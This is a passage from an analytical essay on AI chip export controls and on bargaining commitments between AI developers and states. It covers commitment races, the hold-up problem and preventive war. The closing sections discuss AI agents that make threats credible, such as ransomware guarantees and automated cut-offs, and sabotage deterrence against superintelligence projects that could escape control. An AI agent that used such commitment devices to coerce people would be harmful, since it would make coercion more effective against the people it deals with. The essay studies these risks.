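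No equivalent of CoCom exists today. Washington negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese firms used the gaps between announcements to stockpile DUV machines before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. The United States also relies more on threatening other countries to keep chips from China. Under its November 2026 rule, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require licences, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

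### How much have the controls denied?

Chinese companies have far less computing power than their American rivals. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The H200s in Hong Kong amounted to three times that number, though Huawei's output has probably grown since. Chris McGuire, a former US official who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The forecast for 2027 depends on how many usable chips Chinese factories can produce, which outsiders can only estimate.

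Smuggling has offset part of the loss. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites reports of another $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips after Trump returned to office, or about 40,000 chips at $25,000 each. Prices suggest that smugglers are not meeting demand. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in mainland China in October 2026. If buyers could easily get such servers illegally, competition among smugglers should have pushed the price much lower.

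The gap between the two countries' models is smaller than the gap in chips. The best Chinese models trail American ones by months, according to the estimates cited earlier. Chinese developers have written more efficient software, linked many weaker chips together and rented chips abroad. The controls have made their work more expensive and probably slower, but have not stopped them from building models close to the frontier.

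CoCom's export controls had similarly mixed results. An American official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a US lead of two to five years. The US Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within about a decade. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did, because its factories were bad at copying and spreading the technology they obtained. Chinese companies are much better at this, so technology obtained in the same ways should help China more.

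Critics say American export controls will make China independent of American chips sooner. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, after years of American restrictions on both companies. Huawei has since built a research centre with about 30,000 staff to develop chipmaking machines, and has recruited engineers from foreign suppliers. Chinese AI companies that would once have bought only from Nvidia now use domestic chips, which helps the chipmakers improve them.

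Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2015 its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for much greater domestic production. Both came before the American restrictions on Huawei and long before those of 2022. And when the United States offered China a better chip, the H200, Beijing admitted only a small number and told companies to keep using Chinese chips.

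The H200 is an imperfect test because China had by then faced several years of restrictions and had good reason to distrust American supply. Still, it suggests that selling chips again won't undo the effect of the controls. China probably wanted its own chip industry before the controls, but they gave that industry customers. The government could promise a protected market in 2015, but Tencent had little reason to accept worse chips until it could no longer count on getting better ones.

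A ban on chips increases demand for Chinese substitutes, while a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many substitutes China can make. SMIC has used older DUV machines to make advanced chips, but a smaller share of its chips work than of TSMC's. The United States could in principle sell chips while withholding the machines, which would take some customers from Chinese chipmakers and hold back their production. Beijing can limit chip imports, as it did with the H200, but it can't order ASML to supply the machines.

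## When do commitments to withhold leave both sides worse off?

A party that binds itself first can win better terms. But if both sides try this, as in Schelling's example of letters that cross in the mail, their commitments may conflict, leaving both without a deal.

### When both sides bind themselves

Suppose a developer and a state are dividing 100, and each gets nothing without a deal. If neither commits in advance, they split the 100 equally. Each can instead commit to accepting no less than 80. If only one does so, the other takes the remaining 20, which is better than nothing. If both do, they can't agree, and both get nothing. The table gives the developer's payoff first.

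| | State stays flexible | State commits to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays flexible | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Developer commits to 80 | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

The two sides would always reach a deal if each could see what the other was going to do, but they may fail to reach one if they choose at the same time. Let p be the chance that the state commits. The developer gets 80 × (1 − p) on average by committing, and 50 × (1 − p) + 20 × p by staying flexible. The two are equal when p is 0.6. The state faces the same calculation, so in one equilibrium each side commits with probability 0.6. Both commit 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and the talks then fail. Each side gets 80 × 0.4 = 32 on average, compared with the 50 it would have had if neither had been able to commit.

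Even though negotiators don't choose at random, the 0.6 can stand for each side's guess about what the other will do. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled bargaining in which neither side knows how much the other would lose by backing down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarises Crawford's surprising result that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement if large losses from backing down are unlikely.

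A change to the example shows why unreliable commitments can be tempting. Suppose an attempt to commit works with probability q, and otherwise leaves the party free to give way. If both sides try, each gets 50 × (1 − q²) on average. A party that stays flexible while the other tries gets 50 − 30q. When q is below 0.6, trying is better whatever the other side does, so both try. At q = 0.5, the talks fail 25% of the time and each side expects 37.5. Trying is attractive when q is small because a party gains if only its own attempt works, and a clash, which requires both attempts to work, is unlikely.

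*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes a similar finding from 2008 by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen. If parties can bind themselves only before the talks, and their attempts may fail, they may inevitably make aggressive, incompatible attempts. In the example, if a committed party could take all 100 instead of 80, both sides would try to commit whatever their chance of success, as long as it was less than certain.

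The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon resembled such a clash, since each had committed itself to terms the other rejected. But the record doesn't show whether there were any terms both would have accepted without those commitments.

### Commitments that can be undone at a cost

In Muthoo's (1996) *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, each party can revoke its commitment but loses something by doing so. Under certain assumptions, the model has a single equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with how much it would lose by backing down a little further. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, note that when both sides know these losses, commitments typically affect how the parties divide the gains but waste nothing.

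A simplified, one-round version of the model in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) shows how this works. The parties announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than 100, each party can either stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves and incur a penalty for each unit it concedes. Suppose the penalty per unit is 20 for the developer and 10 for the state.

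If the developer and the state were about to settle at 50 each, the developer could demand 54. By giving way, the state would get 46 and incur a penalty of 40, leaving it with 6, which is better than nothing. The developer would lose 30 by giving way, because its penalty of 80 would exceed its share of 50. The state knows this, so it concedes, and the equal split doesn't last.

When the developer gets 66 and the state gets 34, neither can gain by demanding more. If the developer demands only a little more, it would still rather retreat than have no deal, so the state needn't give in. If it demands much more, the state prefers no deal. The developer gets about two-thirds because its penalty for retreating is twice the state's. A bargainer therefore benefits from a larger penalty on its own retreat, but it also has to leave the other side enough to make retreating better than no deal.

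In the full multi-round model, parties who can renegotiate agree immediately. Other equilibria involve delay, and the parties may start with extreme demands and soften them over time. Delay also occurs in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), where commitments wear off at random. The parties start with incompatible offers and wait until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the terms. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur finds that the outcome approaches a general version of Nash's division as both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero.

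Clashes may be harder to avoid when several parties have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can leave out a member that demands too much. A group of states that must all approve any change to the rules on a chip could therefore lose some of the gains from agreeing.

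People may clash less than the theory predicts. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, pairs divided 12 euros. A proposer made a final offer, and kept 2 euros if the responder refused it. In one version, the responder could first make an irrevocable commitment to a minimum share. A purely selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, but responders typically demanded about half. When both people could commit, they tended to choose an equal split. In later rounds these pairs lost almost none of the money, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost a significant amount through refusals.

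The experiment is encouraging, but a developer and a state arguing about surveillance lack the obvious fair split available to strangers dividing 12 euros. Each side may sincerely believe its own position is the fair one.

### Commitment races

Both parties may lose by hurrying, even if they never commit at the same moment. Each wants to bind itself before the other does, so it may commit before it has learned enough to judge whether the commitment is wise. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, named this problem the "commitment race" in 2019.

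Suppose the developer and the state each need a month to study a possible deal worth 100. If both take the month, they settle at 50 each. A party that rushes, by immediately committing to refuse less than 80, gets 80 unless it has misunderstood the situation and ruled out every workable deal, which has a 30% chance of happening. If only the developer rushes, it expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 and the state expects 0.7 × 20 = 14. If both rush and each is equally likely to commit first, each expects 35. Each party therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but when both rush, each expects 15 less than if both had waited.

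A party may even prefer to commit before it can learn what its opponent has done, because if it learns that the other side has already committed to 80, it does best to accept 20. But a commitment can only influence someone who knows about it, so if both sides avoid finding out, their commitments can clash again and leave both with nothing.

### Devices that make promises and threats believable

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect AI agents to make commitments easier. Unlike a person, an AI system could be built to erase private information after using it. This would help parties who want to cooperate but don't trust each other.

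Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it also makes threats more believable. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore them, because the victim then knows that paying will work. A supplier with a similar device could guarantee to cut off a customer if, and only if, the customer defied its demand. This would make coercion more effective, whether or not the demand was reasonable.

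Letting a machine carry out a threat makes the threat more credible, but the machine can misfire like other automatic triggers. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. If Perimeter had triggered by mistake, there would have been little chance to stop the launch. Keeping a human in charge does not always prevent such mistakes. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted its assessment.

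Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of commitment that AI agents may make and keeping humans involved where the stakes are high. They also propose research on agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. They acknowledge that nobody can fully separate good uses of commitment from bad ones, and that agents able to make such commitments are not yet widespread.

### Would revocable commitments avoid the loss?

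If parties could revoke their commitments or attach conditions to them, they could avoid many of these losses. A developer that discovers a mistake could correct it, and two sides with incompatible demands could step back. But a commitment that its maker can easily undo has less influence on the other side.

In the example with demands of 80, suppose a side loses a fixed amount k if it revokes its commitment. If only the developer commits, the state can hold out and offer 50. The developer would then get 50 − k by revoking and nothing by refusing, so its commitment is believable only if k is above 50. If both sides commit, a side that revokes gets 20 − k, so it will revoke only if k is below 20. Therefore, if k is large enough to make the developer's commitment believable, neither side will revoke to avoid a clash when both have committed.

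Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat weak commitments differently from credible ones. Chlaß and Miettinen report a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the commitment credible, but many responders chose lower penalties.

Making a commitment conditional has a similar weakness. The developer could commit to demanding 80 unless the state has already bound itself, which would prevent a clash. But a state that knows about this condition can bind itself first and take the 80.

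The parties may do better if they can release each other from their commitments but neither can back out alone. If both have committed to 80, they can agree to return to 50 each. The truce between the United States and China in Busan worked somewhat like this, since each suspended some of its restrictions in return for the other doing the same. But both sides kept the power to restore them, so companies still had to prepare for another cut-off.

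### How the fear of a cut-off discourages investment

The power to withhold can reduce the value of a relationship even if nobody uses it. In 1978 the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed what is now called the hold-up problem, which arises when one party has to make an investment that is worth much less outside a particular relationship. Once that party has invested, the other can demand better terms by threatening to leave.

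Suppose a ministry and a developer can produce 100 together and split it equally. The ministry could spend 40 on adapting its systems to the developer's model, which would increase the total to 160. The investment is worthwhile overall, since it adds 60 and costs 40. But if the parties bargain again afterwards and still split the total equally, the ministry's share rises only from 50 to 80. It would spend 40 to gain 30, so it doesn't invest.

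The developer also loses by keeping its freedom to threaten a cut-off and demand more. If it could bind itself in advance to take 60 and keep supplying the service, the ministry would invest and end up with 160 − 60 − 40 = 60. Each side would get 60 instead of 50.

The ministry may also spend money to protect itself. If a backup system costs 10 and gives the ministry 30 during a dispute, its disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 30. It then gets 65 of the original 100, or 55 after paying for the backup, and the developer gets 35. The ministry is 5 better off and the developer 15 worse off, so together they lose the 10 spent on the backup. The backup also has value as insurance if the service might really fail, but here the ministry would buy it only to improve its terms.

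Developers face the same problem as suppliers. A model built for one ministry's classified systems may be worth little to anyone else, and the ministry can threaten to cancel the contract once the developer has paid to build it. A developer that expects this will want payment in advance or will build something it can also sell elsewhere. Contractors that had to remove Claude from their products in 2026 similarly have a reason to make the next model easier to replace, even if closer integration would work better.

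Long contracts can reduce the problem, but a contract between a company and its government may not bind the government firmly. Handing over the model weights would protect the customer's investment but put the developer's at risk, because the customer would then have less reason to keep paying.

### Acting before a denial takes hold

A party that expects to lose access permanently may do more than stop investing. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* starts from a puzzle that economists also find in strikes. Fighting is costly, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer, yet wars still happen. One obstacle to a settlement is the power shift that also worried Patell and Guest, because a side that is growing stronger may not keep its promises.

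Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war today would leave each with 40 every year from now on. One of them is about to lose access to advanced chips for good. Once it has fallen behind, it could get only 10 a year by fighting, so its rival would offer it only about 10. Over ten years, fighting now is worth 400 to the weakening state. Waiting is worth at most 190, if its rival gives it the entire 100 in the first year. Both would be better off sharing the benefits equally every year, but the weakening state doesn't believe its rival would keep sharing them equally.

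The danger depends on how large and lasting the shift is. If only three years mattered, the weakening state could get 120 by either fighting or waiting, so its rival could offer it enough to keep the peace. A state that can make its own chips when denied them, as China is trying to do, also has less reason to fight than one with no other way to catch up.

The historical evidence is limited. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that German fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but never did. Leaders may therefore consider preventive attacks more often than they carry them out.

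### Threatened sabotage of AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this reasoning to a race for superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled such a system might be able to dominate its rivals. If the state lost control of it, everyone could be in danger. In either case, rivals would fear for their survival and might sabotage the project before it succeeded.

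"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the expectation of sabotage by rivals could deter states from trying to gain dominance through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. According to the paper, the threat is already credible without a treaty because large AI projects are hard to hide and protect. The resulting stalemate could delay superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections.

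Like other coercive threats, this one needs an assurance. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, and place large data centres away from cities.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a regime of this kind is possible but doubt it would be stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They mainly worry that states might not detect a dangerous project in time. If a secret project could reach a dangerous level in four months and rivals needed six months to notice and respond, the threat would fail. Frontier training currently uses thousands of advanced chips, which makes it relatively easy to detect, but a future breakthrough might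 greatly reduce the number needed.

The projects' security would also have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. Each act of sabotage might prompt better defences, until there were few ways left to interfere. A state that expected this would have a reason to act early, even against a project that might have turned out to be harmless.

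Leaders might also hesitate to carry out the threat. Barnett and Scher observe that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would dramatically escalate current tensions between the United States and China. If leaders did carry out the threat, the other side might retaliate. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this regime as high, the same as under a US national project to dominate AI.

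Both papers suggest that monitoring could make the situation more stable. Barnett and Scher add that states could give themselves more time to respond by limiting or dismantling AI infrastructure, as they limited and dismantled warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But a regime with inspections and agreed limits would require much of the cooperation that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped deterrence would not need, at least at first. It would also leave states free to build dangerous systems for economic reasons if their rivals didn't object.
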